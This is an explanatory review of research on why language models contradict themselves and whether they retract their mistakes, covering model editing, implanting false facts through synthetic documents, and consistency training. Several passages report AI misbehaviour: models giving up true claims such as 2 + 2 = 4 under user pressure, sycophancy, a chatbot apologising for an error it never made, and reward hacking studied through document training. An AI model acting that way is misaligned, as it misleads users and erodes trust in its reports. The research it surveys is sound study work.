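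In one set of groups, with 15 authors who disagreed widely and left some of their beliefs unstated, violations fell from roughly 15% to less than 4%. Further training on the authors' original texts did not help comparably, so the improvement came from the models' own conclusions and not just from extra training. DebateLab@KIT's *Can Large Language Models Rationally Revise Their Beliefs?*, a summary of the research, compares a newly trained model's views to hearsay. By that analogy, self-training is the model's first chance to think through what it has heard.

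The second study also found fewer cycles after self-training, but not every measure improved. If one statement implies another, a model that assumes the first should be almost certain of the second. The models often weren't, and self-training didn't help on average, though most of the failures involved conclusions the models had strongly disbelieved at first.

The artificial language had no true ranking, so the experiments can't show whether consistency made the models more accurate. In the toll example, two of the three authors say the bridge charges no toll, and they may be right. Betz and Richardson acknowledge that they don't know how far aggregation explains the contradictions of models trained on natural language, or whether the same remedy would work on those models.

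### What each account predicts

If a model contradicts itself because it plays different characters, changing the speaker but not the question should shift its answers on many subjects at once, towards what that kind of speaker would say. Simhi and colleagues found that prompts imitating particular kinds of people led models to give wrong answers to questions they had reliably got right. But a prompt that only asked for accuracy had the same effect, and it doesn't obviously introduce a new character.

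If contradictions come from fragments, they should vary with topic, language and wording even when the speaker stays the same. Much of the evidence fits this. Models contradict themselves when a tester translates a claim or rewords a mathematics problem, and neither change does much to prompt them to play a different speaker.

Aggregation predicts that contradictions will mirror disagreement in the training text, even if the speaker and wording stay the same. In an experiment that Hofweber and colleagues report, models' probabilities followed the amount of inconsistency in their training data, which fits this prediction. But aggregation can't easily explain contradictions on logic puzzles, where the question supplies all the facts.

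These accounts can all be partly right. Betz and Richardson present theirs as adding to other explanations, not replacing them. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that a model's weights contain many routes from a question to an answer, some leading to contradictory conclusions, and that the model's current persona determines which routes are open. This is close to fragmentation, with personas as the settings in which different beliefs are active.

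### One product, one conversation

A person who asks a chatbot about the bridge uses one product with one name. If she gets 1932 on Monday and 1934 on Tuesday, it doesn't help her to learn that the answers came from two conversations or two personas. If two clerks in a records office gave her different dates, she could fairly say that the office had contradicted itself, though neither clerk had. Her complaint would be about responsibility for the statements, and an office can be responsible for them without having beliefs of its own.

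Training also makes it harder to divide a model into many believers. Developers train chatbots to act as the same helpful assistant in nearly every conversation. Beckmann and Butlin point out that if this training succeeded completely, a model would have only one persona, and counting personas across conversations would give one mind per model. Both dates would then come from the same believer.

Contradictions within a single conversation are harder for the character account to explain. When DeepSeek-V3.1 contradicted itself in games of twenty questions, it used the same weights and played one role throughout each game, so every candidate in the table identifies a single believer. Saying that the character changed between turns explains nothing if the contradiction is the only evidence of the change. A single believer could have fragmented beliefs, but this explanation requires the model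 to have had conflicting beliefs about its secret number. It may have had no belief about the number, since the context never recorded one.

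## Is a model committed to what it says, and does it take back its mistakes?

In a game of twenty questions, a model may tell a player that its secret number is above 50 and later that it is below 40. The model may have no belief about the number, but the player can still complain that the two answers can't both be true. Her complaint is about commitment. Speakers who assert something take on a public obligation to defend the claim or withdraw it when challenged. Commitments depend on what a speaker has said to others, so an observer can identify them from the conversation without knowing what the speaker believes.

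### Commitment without belief

The philosopher Charles Hamblin set out this idea in his 1970 book *Fallacies*. In his account of dialogue, each participant has a commitment store, a list of what that participant has stated or conceded. The list need not match the participant's real beliefs. Each move in the dialogue changes the lists according to fixed rules, and in simplified form three of them are:

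- A statement goes into the speaker's store. It also goes into the hearer's store unless the hearer denies it, declines it or asks for a reason.
- A speaker who is asked for a reason must give one or withdraw the statement.
- If a speaker's store contains an open contradiction, the other participant can demand that the speaker resolve it by withdrawing something.

Suppose a model says that a bridge opened in 1932 and, later in the same conversation, that it opened in 1934. Once the user points out the contradiction, the model has to withdraw one of the dates, whether it believed either of them or was guessing. Silence also counts as agreement under the first rule, so if the user remarks that the bridge opened in 1934 and the model just answers the next question, it has accepted that date.

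The philosopher Robert Brandom distinguishes being committed to a claim from being entitled to it. People who assert something take on a duty to justify it and allow their hearers to repeat it on their authority. Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. A speaker who has given both dates is therefore committed to both and entitled to neither. Speakers ordinarily resolve this by retracting a claim. Quietly switching to the other date isn't enough, because the first commitment remains.

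Within one conversation, the context can serve as a commitment store because it contains what both sides have said. Separate conversations usually share no such record, so it matters who bears the commitment. If a model gives one user the date 1932 and another 1934, the two dates appear together only if someone else, such as the company that runs the chatbot, records both.

### Who bears the commitment

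In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two conditions for a system to make assertions of its own. Its outputs must have the function of describing things, and the agents it interacts with must be able to sanction it. They argue that a model trained only to predict text fails the first condition. A model fine-tuned to give correct or well-grounded answers may meet the first condition but fails the second.

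In a passage quoted in Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Butlin and Viebahn explain what a sanction requires. Hearers must keep track of a speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. They argue that two earlier chatbots, LaMDA and Sparrow, fail the last requirement because the chatbots have no interests, so nothing can be good or bad for them. Users can rate an answer as poor, and developers can train on the ratings, but this does the system no harm.

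Whether this rules out commitment depends on what sanctions are for. If they are meant to keep speakers careful, training on ratings does something similar, though it improves later versions of the model and does nothing about the answer that misled the user. Sanctions may instead be meant to give a misled hearer some power over the speaker, and a chatbot's user has very little.

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, also concludes that current models cannot assert, but for a different reason:

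1. A cooperative speaker must have "discursive respect" for the hearer, which is a disposition to give proper weight to the hearer's goal in the conversation and to act accordingly.
2. Current language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. So they are incapable of cooperative speech.
4. Making an assertion requires the ability to pass on knowledge in the way that people's most successful assertions do.
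5. That ability requires the ability to speak cooperatively.
6. So current language models cannot make assertions.

Almotahari defends step 2 by appeal to reciprocity. If one of two parties working together shows the other this kind of respect, the other owes it in return, because withholding it would be free-riding. But we don't owe it to language models, so they can't be showing it to us. This is open to doubt, because a model might reliably take its users' goals into account and still be owed nothing, if it is not the sort of thing that anyone can wrong. Almotahari could reply that respect involves deliberation and that models don't deliberate, but that would make the point about reciprocity unnecessary.

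He also considers the objection that a model's statements may work in the same way as a person's, since passengers learn the same thing from an airport announcement whether an employee or a computer makes it. He replies that unless a model's statements depend on cooperation, they pass on knowledge in a different way from a person's, and he suggests that models may be like reliable clocks. If so, a model that gives conflicting dates is like a clock tower whose faces show different times. The model has nothing to retract, and people can only repair it or stop trusting it. However, users do ask chatbots for their reasons and get them to withdraw statements, which nobody can do with a clock.

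Several philosophers assign the commitment to the people behind the chatbot, holding that it speaks as a proxy for its makers or owners. Löhr accepts this for simple voice assistants. If a customer orders chocolate through Alexa and gets socks, Amazon owes the apology. He rejects it for more sophisticated chatbots that go on learning from their users. Suppose a future Alexa tells its owner that the sun is shining when it isn't. People who assert something are answerable to their hearers in particular for its truth, so someone should answer to the owner for the mistake. Löhr thinks this can't be Amazon, because it neither controlled nor foresaw the remark and sold the device with a warning that it would make mistakes while it learned.

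Löhr argues that when a chatbot makes a statement, someone should answer for it, but nobody suitable exists. He calls this a "speech act responsibility gap". He thinks we must either extend our notion of responsibility to chatbots or conclude that they don't really speak, and he prefers the first.

The gap looks smaller for a chatbot whose weights stay fixed while people use it, because its developer can't blame a wrong date on the chatbot still learning from one owner. A duty to correct a mistake also doesn't depend on having foreseen it, and newspapers print corrections of errors that their owners could not have predicted.

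Hamblin's rules require only a record of what each side has said and certain ways of changing that record, and none of these arguments shows that a model can't follow them. Researchers can therefore test whether a model withdraws a false statement when it has the information to recognise the mistake.

### Answers the model could have corrected

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, ran such a test. They count it as a retraction if a model, without prompting, immediately acknowledges that its answer is wrong or doesn't meet the user's request. It doesn't have to supply the right answer. They used two kinds of question that often lead to mistakes. One asks for someone with a given profession and birthplace. The other asks for a child of a named parent, which models find hard because of the reversal curse. They built a separate test for each model:

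1. They collected the model's answers. Asked to name a politician born in New York City, for example, a model might answer "Hillary Clinton".
2. In separate conversations, they asked the model where Clinton was born and what her profession was.
3. They kept a wrong answer only if the model's replies to these checks conflicted with it. A model that gave another city as Clinton's birthplace had the information it needed to reject her as an answer.
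4. They put the answer back after the original question, as the start of the model's own reply, and let the model continue writing.

The tests also included right answers, to show whether models withdrew those too. A larger model judged which continuations were retractions, and it agreed with human judgements on 77 of 80 examples. Yang and Jia report two measures:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{wrong answers retracted}}{\text{all wrong answers}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{wrong answers retracted}}{\text{all answers retracted}}$$

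| Model | Recall on profession and birthplace | Recall on children of a named parent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11.2% | 2.9% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 13.2% | 1.5% |

Even the best model failed to retract 74% of its wrong answers, although it contradicted every one of them when asked separately. When models did retract an answer, they were mostly right to do so. On the birthplace questions, 88–99% of the retracted answers were wrong.

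Small changes to the prompt greatly changed these rates. On the birthplace questions, Llama's recall rose from 26% to 46% when the question began "Can you name", and fell to 6% when the prompt ended with "Just name one." Llama also usually stopped right after the name, before it could retract it. When the researchers added "is" after the name to make Llama continue, recall on the birthplace questions rose to 57%, but recall on the questions about parents didn't improve. So some of the retractions were missing because the model's answers were so short.

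### What the model takes to be true as it answers

A model that doesn't retract a wrong answer may have represented the answer as true while writing it, or it may have represented it as false and still not retracted it. To find out which, Yang and Jia trained probes on a model's activations just after it had read each of 2,400 trivia answers, half of them wrong, from unrelated sets of questions. They then applied the probes to the birthplace and parent questions.

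The probes were poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, even though the models could do so in separate conversations. The probes were much better at predicting which answers a model would retract. Yang and Jia conclude that a model retracts an answer if it takes it to be false at that moment, and that it takes many of its wrong answers to be true.

Uncertainty predicted retraction poorly. Yang and Jia had Llama answer each question five times and checked whether it was more likely to retract the answers it gave less often. How often Llama gave an answer predicted retraction with an AUROC of only 0.533, where 0.5 is chance. If the bridge model behaves the same way, it will be hardly more likely to withdraw its rarer answer, 1934, than 1932.

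A probe trained to detect truth that then fails to do so may be detecting something else, such as how well a name seems to fit the question. Yang and Jia therefore tested whether the property the probes detect actually influences retraction. For each layer $l$ of the model, they took the average activations after right trivia answers, $h_l^+$, and after wrong ones, $h_l^-$. They then shifted the activations at the end of a new answer along the difference:

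$$v_l = h_l^+ - h_l^-, \qquad h_l' = h_l \pm \alpha v_l$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the shift. Subtracting $v_l$ moves the model towards treating its answer as wrong, and made all three models retract more than 70% of their answers. Adding $v_l$ reduced retractions almost to zero.

This is good evidence that the property matters, because the vector came from unrelated trivia, not from examples of retraction. But steering did not make the models better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. On the birthplace questions, Llama's recall rose from 26% to 93%, but its precision fell from 90% to 52%. About half the answers in that set were wrong, so retracting answers at random would have given much the same precision.

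Steering works partly by keeping the model writing. Without steering, Llama stopped right after its answer 74% of the time, but when steered towards "wrong" it almost never did. When it continues, it often adds a detail such as the person's birthplace, which can expose the mistake.

Steering also had an effect when the researchers had already made the model continue. They traced much of this effect to attention, which lets a model draw on earlier tokens, using attention weights to set how much it takes from each token and value vectors to set what it takes. Copying the value vectors from a steered model into an unsteered one raised recall on the birthplace questions from 57% to 98%, while copying the most affected attention weights raised it only to 59%. So steering seems to change how the model represents its answer more than how strongly it attends to that answer.

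The method also had some effect on mathematics. Yang and Jia took 188 problems that Llama had got wrong and steered the model around the point where it first went wrong in its working. Steering towards "wrong" led it to the right final answer in 38% of cases. Steering in the opposite direction did so in 18%, so nearly half of the improvement may come from disturbing the model, whatever the direction.

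If Yang and Jia's interpretation is right, the model represents Clinton as a correct answer when it names her and as an incorrect one when asked about her birthplace. This resembles Lewis's fragmented beliefs about the streets of Princeton. It is also closer to error than to a slip of the tongue, because the model represents the false answer as true when it gives it.

### Training a model to retract

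Yang and Jia also fine-tuned the models to retract wrong answers. In the training examples, "is the correct answer" followed each right answer and "is not the correct answer" followed each wrong one. On new questions of the same two kinds, Llama's recall, the share of its wrong answers that it retracted, rose from 26% to 85% for birthplaces and from 15% to 90% for children of a named parent.

On the birthplace questions, precision fell from 90% to 78%. If half the answers in the test were right, Llama withdrew about 24% of its right answers, up from 3%. That is a drawback for anyone who relies on the model, since it gives them reason to doubt many correct answers.

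After fine-tuning, the original probes separated right answers from wrong ones better than before, and the original steering vectors still changed how often the model retracted. Yang and Jia infer that the model had become better at judging its answers and had not just learned a phrase for retracting them. But they tested it on the kinds of question it was trained on, so we don't know whether it would also catch mistakes on other kinds, such as a wrong date for a bridge.

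They achieved something similar without fine-tuning. They trained a second probe on Llama's own right and wrong answers to predict whether each new answer was correct, then steered the model based on the prediction. Recall on the birthplace questions reached 74%, with 81% precision.

We can't infer from these results how often the best current models retract their mistakes. The main tests used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 70B did better, retracting 53% of its wrong answers on a separate birthplace test. Yang and Jia also left out reasoning models, which often interrupt themselves with remarks such as "Wait, no". If a model corrects itself in its reasoning, before it answers the user, it has not yet publicly committed to anything and so has nothing to retract.

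### Giving way under pressure

Models also withdraw statements that are true. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) tests whether models protect certain basic claims even when they can't answer an argument against them. People are thought to protect claims like 2 + 2 = 4 this way because so many of their other beliefs depend on them. The researchers tried to get eight models available in October 2025, and eight successors available in February 2026, to accept that 2 + 2 = 5, that the Earth is flat, that evolution is false, that the Moon landing was fake and that Barcelona is the capital of Spain.

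The prompts contained no evidence for any of these claims. Some appealed to friendship and said that partners should share beliefs. Others pointed out that the model had only its training text to go on and could not verify that text, or used the model's earlier concessions against it. A model counted as giving way if it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgement, but not if it admitted uncertainty and still affirmed the truth.

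Every October 2025 model gave way, typically within three to eight turns. Some of the February 2026 models resisted appeals to friendship but gave way to sceptical arguments. They first conceded that their confidence only reflected their training data, then applied this to particular facts, and finally abandoned the fact in question.

This shows that each model can be made to give way, but not how often it does. The researchers ran each 20-turn dialogue five times and recorded a model as giving way at a turn if it did so in any run. A model therefore had 100 opportunities to give way on each claim.

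In a supplement to an earlier version of the paper, Sokol and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 held firm on all five claims, while the smaller GPT-5 mini gave way on all five. In 12 of 19 cases, the model first gave way when asked for "faithful leaning", which meant relying on the user's view in place of data the model couldn't verify. GPT-5.2 offered to reason from the premise that the Earth is flat but refused to affirm it. But when the researchers gave it a "friendly" personality, it gave way on the Moon landing and put the probability at 50% when pressed for a number. So whether a model holds firm depends on the operator's instructions as well as on the model.

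Some models later took back their concessions. GPT-5 mini did so on several of the claims. Gemini 3 Pro stated that evolution is false, but after more pressure it refused to repeat the claim and acknowledged that its earlier statement contradicted the scientific consensus. Gemini's reply was a proper retraction because it identified the false statement and explained what was wrong with it.

Sokol and colleagues conclude that models treat even basic facts as contested claims, defending them until they have no rebuttal and then dropping them. They add that no model, when it gave way, kept the fact while admitting it could not answer the argument. But by their definition, a model that did this would not have given way. They also acknowledge that some models may have been playing along without saying so, and that they didn't run the same test on people.

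A model that tells a user both that the Earth is round and that it is flat is committed to both claims, even if it was only playing along, unless the pretence was clear to the user. The sceptical arguments don't justify the change either. If a model should distrust its training text because it can't verify it, it should distrust the user's word for the same reason. At most, these arguments could support suspending judgement, and they apply equally to every other claim about the world.

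### When a withdrawal is informative

Models need to withdraw their false statements and keep their true ones, so more retraction is not always better. Suppose a model gives 100 dates, of which 80 are right, and users question every one. It withdraws 12 of the 20 wrong dates and 16 of the 80 right ones. It has withdrawn most of its mistakes, but 16 of the 28 dates it withdrew (57%) were right, so a user who knows only that the model withdrew a date should still think the date is more likely right than wrong.

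*Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* proposes a modest standard for how models should respond to challenges. On average, a model should not defer more often when it is confident in its answer than when it is unsure. For example, if a model is 95% confident of one date and 60% confident of another, it should not be more willing to give up the first. The standard allows that some models may reasonably defer to users more than others, and that the right amount may depend on the task.

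*Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) found that increasing a model's size alone did not make it more consistent in logical conversations. Further training on code and mathematics did, but models trained this way also made more logical errors.

### Apology without repair

Chatbots often apologise when a user complains, whether or not they withdraw anything. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) describes a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot that began with a user saying that one of its earlier answers had been wrong and had cost them $130. That answer was nowhere in the conversation, but Copilot replied that it was really sorry, asked what the topic had been, and added that the user's trust was important to it.

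Magnus and colleagues compare such apologies to the recorded message a bank plays to callers on hold. They contrast these apologies with what the philosopher Nick Smith calls a categorical apology, which has twelve typical features, including accepting responsibility, feeling appropriate emotions and committing oneself to reform. Smith regards this as an ideal, so an apology can fall short of it and still be genuine. But Magnus and colleagues argue that chatbots can't apologise at all, because they lack the kind of moral agency that an apology requires. An apology also requires beliefs and attitudes about oneself, they say, and a chatbot only echoes the first-person language in its training text.

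They also ask whether it would help users to treat the apologies as real. A user who treats a chatbot's statement about a bridge as an assertion may learn something about the bridge, but treating its apology as sincere only adds to a fiction about the chatbot. They allow that apologies could be informative if a chatbot apologised more for worse mistakes and refused to apologise when it had made none. A chatbot that gives in to false objections doesn't do this.

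A retraction can be useful even if the accompanying apology is empty. In another of their examples, a user asked a Llama chatbot why it wouldn't provide links to its sources. It said that links could violate copyright or look like endorsements, and apologised for any inconvenience. When the user objected, it admitted that it did not know the reasons for the policy and should not have made those claims. It also apologised again, but the retraction was useful because the user learned that the reasons were unfounded.

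Chatbots may also promise to do better. Löhr imagines Alexa telling its owner that it will be more careful about the time in future. An ordinary chatbot may keep such a promise during the same conversation, because the promise and the complaint are in its context. The next conversation starts without either unless the product saves them.

### What retraction can correct

In a thorough retraction, the model identifies the false statement and withdraws whatever it inferred from that statement, as a reason maintenance system would. If the model has told a user that the bridge opened in 1934 and will therefore turn 100 in 2034, it should withdraw both the opening date and the centenary. The user then has a correct record, even if philosophers disagree about who was committed to the original claim.

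A retraction doesn't change the model's weights, so it doesn't help anyone outside that conversation. Suppose the bridge opened in 1932 and 1,000 people ask about it in separate conversations. The model will tell about 300 of them that it opened in 1934. If it retracts 26% of those wrong answers, the highest rate in Yang and Jia's main tests, 78 people will see a correction and the other 222 won't. The next 1,000 people can expect the same, even if everyone before them complained. To help them, the developer would have to change the weights, or someone would have to warn them that the model's dates conflict.

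## Can retraining make a model consistent without making it wrong?

A retraction corrects only one conversation, so a developer who wants every user to get the same date for the bridge has to change the model's weights. The three main ways to do this are to edit a single fact, fine-tune the model on documents that state the fact, or train the model to give matching answers to related prompts. Editing and document training require someone to supply the right answer. Training for agreement can work without one, so a developer can apply it to thousands of questions at once, but the model may learn to give a wrong answer consistently.

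### Editing single facts

Research on model editing usually represents a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the bridge", "opened in" and "1932". Editing changes the weights until the model completes "The bridge opened in" with "1932", and a few steps of ordinary training on that sentence can do this. It is much harder to update the model's other answers that depend on the date without changing the rest.

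Some early methods trained a second network to work out the change. If $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x$ for the question, $\hat{y}$ for the model's current answer and $y^*$ for the answer the developer wants, the new weights are

$$\theta^* = \theta + g(x, \hat{y}, y^*, \theta)$$

where $g$ is the second network. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, improved a method of this kind and tested what else an edit changed. If an edit makes a model accept "A viper is a vertebrate", the model should also accept "A viper has a brain". Its verdict on "A viper is venomous" should stay as it was, because an animal with a backbone may or may not be venomous.

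For a single edit, ordinary training generally worked better than the learned editors. Every method did much worse when the researchers made several edits in a row, and the existing learned editor failed almost completely until they trained it on sequences of edits. They noted that earlier studies had mostly counted how often a method could replace an answer with a plausible alternative, whether or not the original was wrong. Correcting wrong answers proved harder. Edits were most likely to have side effects on answers that were already wrong, perhaps because many of those were guesses. The models had about 100 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

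*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) measured how far a model updates related facts after one fact is edited. The researchers trained a small model from scratch on sentences about a partly invented world, in which some facts make others more likely. For example, where people studied affects their likely occupation. A separate statistical model applied the laws of probability to the same data to calculate the answer a rational agent would give after each edit. In one case, the researchers changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician.

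The edited model gave the new answer to the edited sentence every time, and its answers about other people hardly changed. But when the edit should have changed another fact about the same person, the model got that fact right only 1% of the time. It also often failed to accept a sentence saying that the new fact "is true". The model had only 83 million parameters and handled "and", "or" and "not" badly even before the edits, so a larger model might do much better. The result still shows that success on the edited sentence is poor evidence about the model's other answers.

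Suppose the bridge opened in 1932, but a model always says that it opened in 1934 and will turn 100 in 2034. If an edit corrects the opening date but not the centenary, the model goes from being consistently wrong to contradicting itself.

### What should follow from an edit

When a developer changes one of a model's beliefs, it isn't always clear which others should change. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues list twelve problems with the idea of editing a model's beliefs, several of which come from the theory of belief revision. If someone learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, that fact alone doesn't settle whether both are American, both Canadian, or both something else. Similarly, a model may hold that a mayor opened the bridge in 1934 and took office in 1933. If a developer changes the opening to 1932, either a different mayor opened the bridge or this one took office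 earlier. As in formal belief revision, something other than the new fact has to determine which belief to give up.

Other problems on the list are particular to language models. Developers train a model on a fixed body of text, so training never requires it to take in a new fact and revise its other answers. There is little reason to expect a few more training steps to produce that skill. A model can also be 80% sure of a date in two ways. It can give the date in 80% of its answers, or always write "I am 80% sure that it was 1932". An edit that raises the probability of "1932" to 95% may leave the model's stated confidence at 80%.

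The problem of many possible worlds is less serious for a developer correcting a mistake than for a researcher testing an editing method with an invented fact. The bridge has a real history, so the developer can look up who was mayor in 1932 and test the model against the right answer, whereas nobody can look up what would follow if the moon were made of cheese. Having right answers to test against still doesn't define rational revision for a model.

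### Fine-tuning on documents

In synthetic document fine-tuning, a developer writes several paragraphs describing a world in which a given fact is true, including background and likely consequences. A language model then writes thousands of documents that fit the description, such as news articles and textbook passages, and the developer fine-tunes the target model on them.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied how deeply models believe facts implanted in this way. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, into a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Each run used 40,000 documents and as many ordinary web pages. The facts ranged from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

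The researchers tested whether a model used the fact when the prompt didn't mention it. For the cake fact, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. They then challenged the model. In one test, they told it that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. In another, a second model argued against the fact for four turns.

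The fine-tuned models mostly passed both kinds of test, except on the least plausible facts. Models given the fact only in their instructions used it in related tasks but often dropped it when challenged. An advanced editing method did poorly throughout. Extra reasoning made little difference to a fine-tuned Qwen model, which rarely reversed its conclusions.

Training on paraphrases of the description was enough for the model to answer direct questions, but it applied the fact more widely when the documents were more varied. This may explain why document training does better than editing on indirect questions. But the description already includes some of the fact's consequences, so we can't tell how many the model would have worked out itself.

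Implausible facts had less predictable effects. Retraining a model on the inverse cube law introduced a contradiction. The model used the law to solve physics problems, but when asked to find the mistake in a text that stated the law, it correctly picked out the law.

Slocum and colleagues also looked for differences inside a smaller model. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts and trained probes to separate false statements from true ones across many subjects. The probes still classified most of the implanted falsehoods as false, but not the most plausible ones. They may have picked up a quirk of the synthetic documents, which used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, so the result doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the falsehoods they detected. Smith and colleagues add that checking an implanted belief is much the same problem as checking any other belief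 a model might have, so role-play and dependence on context remain possible explanations.

Changing what a model states may not change how later training affects it. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained models on synthetic documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as acceptable, and the models then described it favourably. Models that learn to reward hack can become misaligned more broadly. The researchers hoped the document training would prevent this, but it didn't. They found that its effects were predictable when it added new associations, but not when it had to override existing ones.

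Most of this research implants falsehoods so that researchers can be sure the belief came from the training. That fine-tuning can change a model's answers so thoroughly is encouraging for a developer with a correct record of the bridge's date. But Hase, Kozareva and colleagues found that editing a model to correct its mistakes was harder than editing it to add new ones, and the same may be true of fine-tuning. If the developer's record is wrong, the retrained model may keep giving the wrong date even when a user corrects it.

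### One model for many facts

Document training needs a new run for each set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to avoid this by training one model on documents about thousands of facts. Before each document, they put its fact in a marked slot in the prompt. The developer can then put a new fact in the slot without retraining. On simple questions about facts not used in training, the original model acted on the fact without citing the prompt 9% of the time. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

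When challenged, the model was less firm than one trained on documents about that single fact. The researchers also rewarded it for using facts without mentioning the slot, and its scores generally improved. They warn that these scores are harder to trust because the training directly rewarded part of what the tests measure. A more basic limit for correcting contradictions is that the method makes a model accept whatever the developer puts in the slot, so its answers about the bridge would be only as accurate as that entry.

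### Training for agreement

Developers can train a model to give consistent answers without starting from a particular fact. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train models on how their answers relate to each other, because many failures don't show up in single answers. For example, a model that gives one date to a user who favours 1932 and another to a user who favours 1934 may sound sensible both times.

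They propose a consistency score $\phi$, which might be 0 when two answers agree and −1 when they don't. Training then aims to maximise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[\phi]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures how well the model does on single questions, $\mathbb{E}[\phi]$ is its average consistency score, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to consistency. Pres and colleagues include $\mathcal{L}$ because a model could otherwise get a perfect consistency score trivially, for instance by giving the same answer to every question.

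The bridge shows the problem on a single question. If it opened in 1932, the scores are:

| Model's answers | Average consistency score | Share of answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1932 in 70%, 1934 in 30% | −0.42 | 70% |
| Always 1932 | 0 | 100% |
| Always 1934 | 0 | 0% |

A model that always says a bridge opened in 1934, when it opened in 1932, is perfectly consistent and always wrong. Adding accuracy to the score helps only if it counts for enough. Suppose the score is $\mathcal{L}$, the share of right answers, minus $\lambda$ times the chance that two answers disagree, with $\lambda = 2$. A model that answers 1932 70% of the time and 1934 the rest scores 0.7 − 2 × 0.42 = −0.14, which is worse than the 0 for always answering 1934. Always answering 1932 scores 1, but the developer can't work out these accuracy scores without knowing when the bridge opened.

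In practice, the training target often comes from the model itself. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) describes two ways to do this. One samples the model's answer to a plain prompt and trains the model to give the same answer when the prompt also contains a distraction, such as the user's opinion. The other trains the model so that its internal activations on the prompt with the distraction are similar to those on the plain prompt.

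*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compared training on answers with training on activations. Both reduced sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, by similar amounts. Training on answers protected better against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Training on activations had almost no effect on how often the model refused harmless requests.

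These methods suit cases where the plain answer is good and an irrelevant cue spoils it, but they don't improve the plain answer. If the model happens to say 1934 when the developer samples it, the training will teach it to say 1934 whatever the user thinks. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* also cites a 2026 study by Africa and Mani, which found that consistency training can worsen a model's existing misalignment.

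Taking a vote among the model's answers is one way to get a better training target. In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) asked a model each question in 4 to 15 formats. If more than half of the formats produced the same answer, they trained the model to give that answer in all of them and pulled the less confident responses towards the more confident ones. They skipped questions without a majority answer.

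Across 11 sets of classification questions, agreement rose by an average of 11.6%, and the average F1 score, a measure of accuracy, rose by 8.9%. An older method, which pulled all the answers towards their average, slightly reduced agreement in the same tests. The gain in accuracy is good evidence that consistency training needn't make a model worse. It also fits the researchers' explanation that right answers tend to agree with each other more than wrong ones do.

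Majority voting can pick the wrong answer when errors have a common source, such as a widespread misconception. If a model is asked in ten wordings when a bridge opened, and seven produce 1932 and three produce 1934, training on the majority answer teaches it to say 1932 every time. If the bridge actually opened in 1934, the training removes the only right answers the model gave. Faghih and colleagues found that models often get at least one wording of a question right, which suggests that the information is present but hard to retrieve. Majority voting uses that information only when most wordings produce the right answer.

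*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared models' accuracy with their consistency across reworded questions. Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones tended to be more consistent, with a correlation of 0.79. Among smaller models, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.51. Consistency is therefore a poor guide to accuracy in weak models, which most need correction.

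### Keeping the answers outside the model

A model's answers can also become more consistent without any change to its weights. Kassner (2025), in *Consistency and completeness of knowledge acquired by language models*, describes a system that stores a model's past answers in a separate memory and consults related ones when a new question arrives. BeliefBank, an early version from 2021, used a program to check the stored answers against a set of rules. When answers conflicted, the program looked for the set of changes with the lowest total penalty, where changing an answer carried a higher penalty if the model had been confident of it. The system then added relevant stored answers to the context of later questions.

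Unlike a model's weights, such a memory has separate entries, so an editor can inspect or correct a single one. But it affects the model's answers only when the system uses it. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues point out that this kind of method doesn't change the model's answers to all the other questions that might be relevant.

The answers in the memory can also be consistent but false. Suppose the rule is that a bridge that opened before 1933 charges a toll. The memory holds two of the model's answers about a bridge: that it opened before 1933, with 70% confidence, and that it charges no toll, with 80% confidence. These answers conflict, and the smallest change that fixes the conflict is to reverse the answer about the date, because the model is less confident in it. If the bridge did open in 1932 and does charge a toll, this repair increases the number of false answers from one to two.

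### When a model rejects its own answer

Developers increasingly have models check their own work, which produces another kind of conflict. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, asks what should happen when an AI agent keeps a conclusion it judges unjustified, a condition philosophers call epistemic akrasia. It seems natural that the agent should give up the conclusion. A developer could enforce this with a veto that withdraws any conclusion that fails the agent's self-assessment, and could also reward the agent whenever its conclusions and self-assessments agree.

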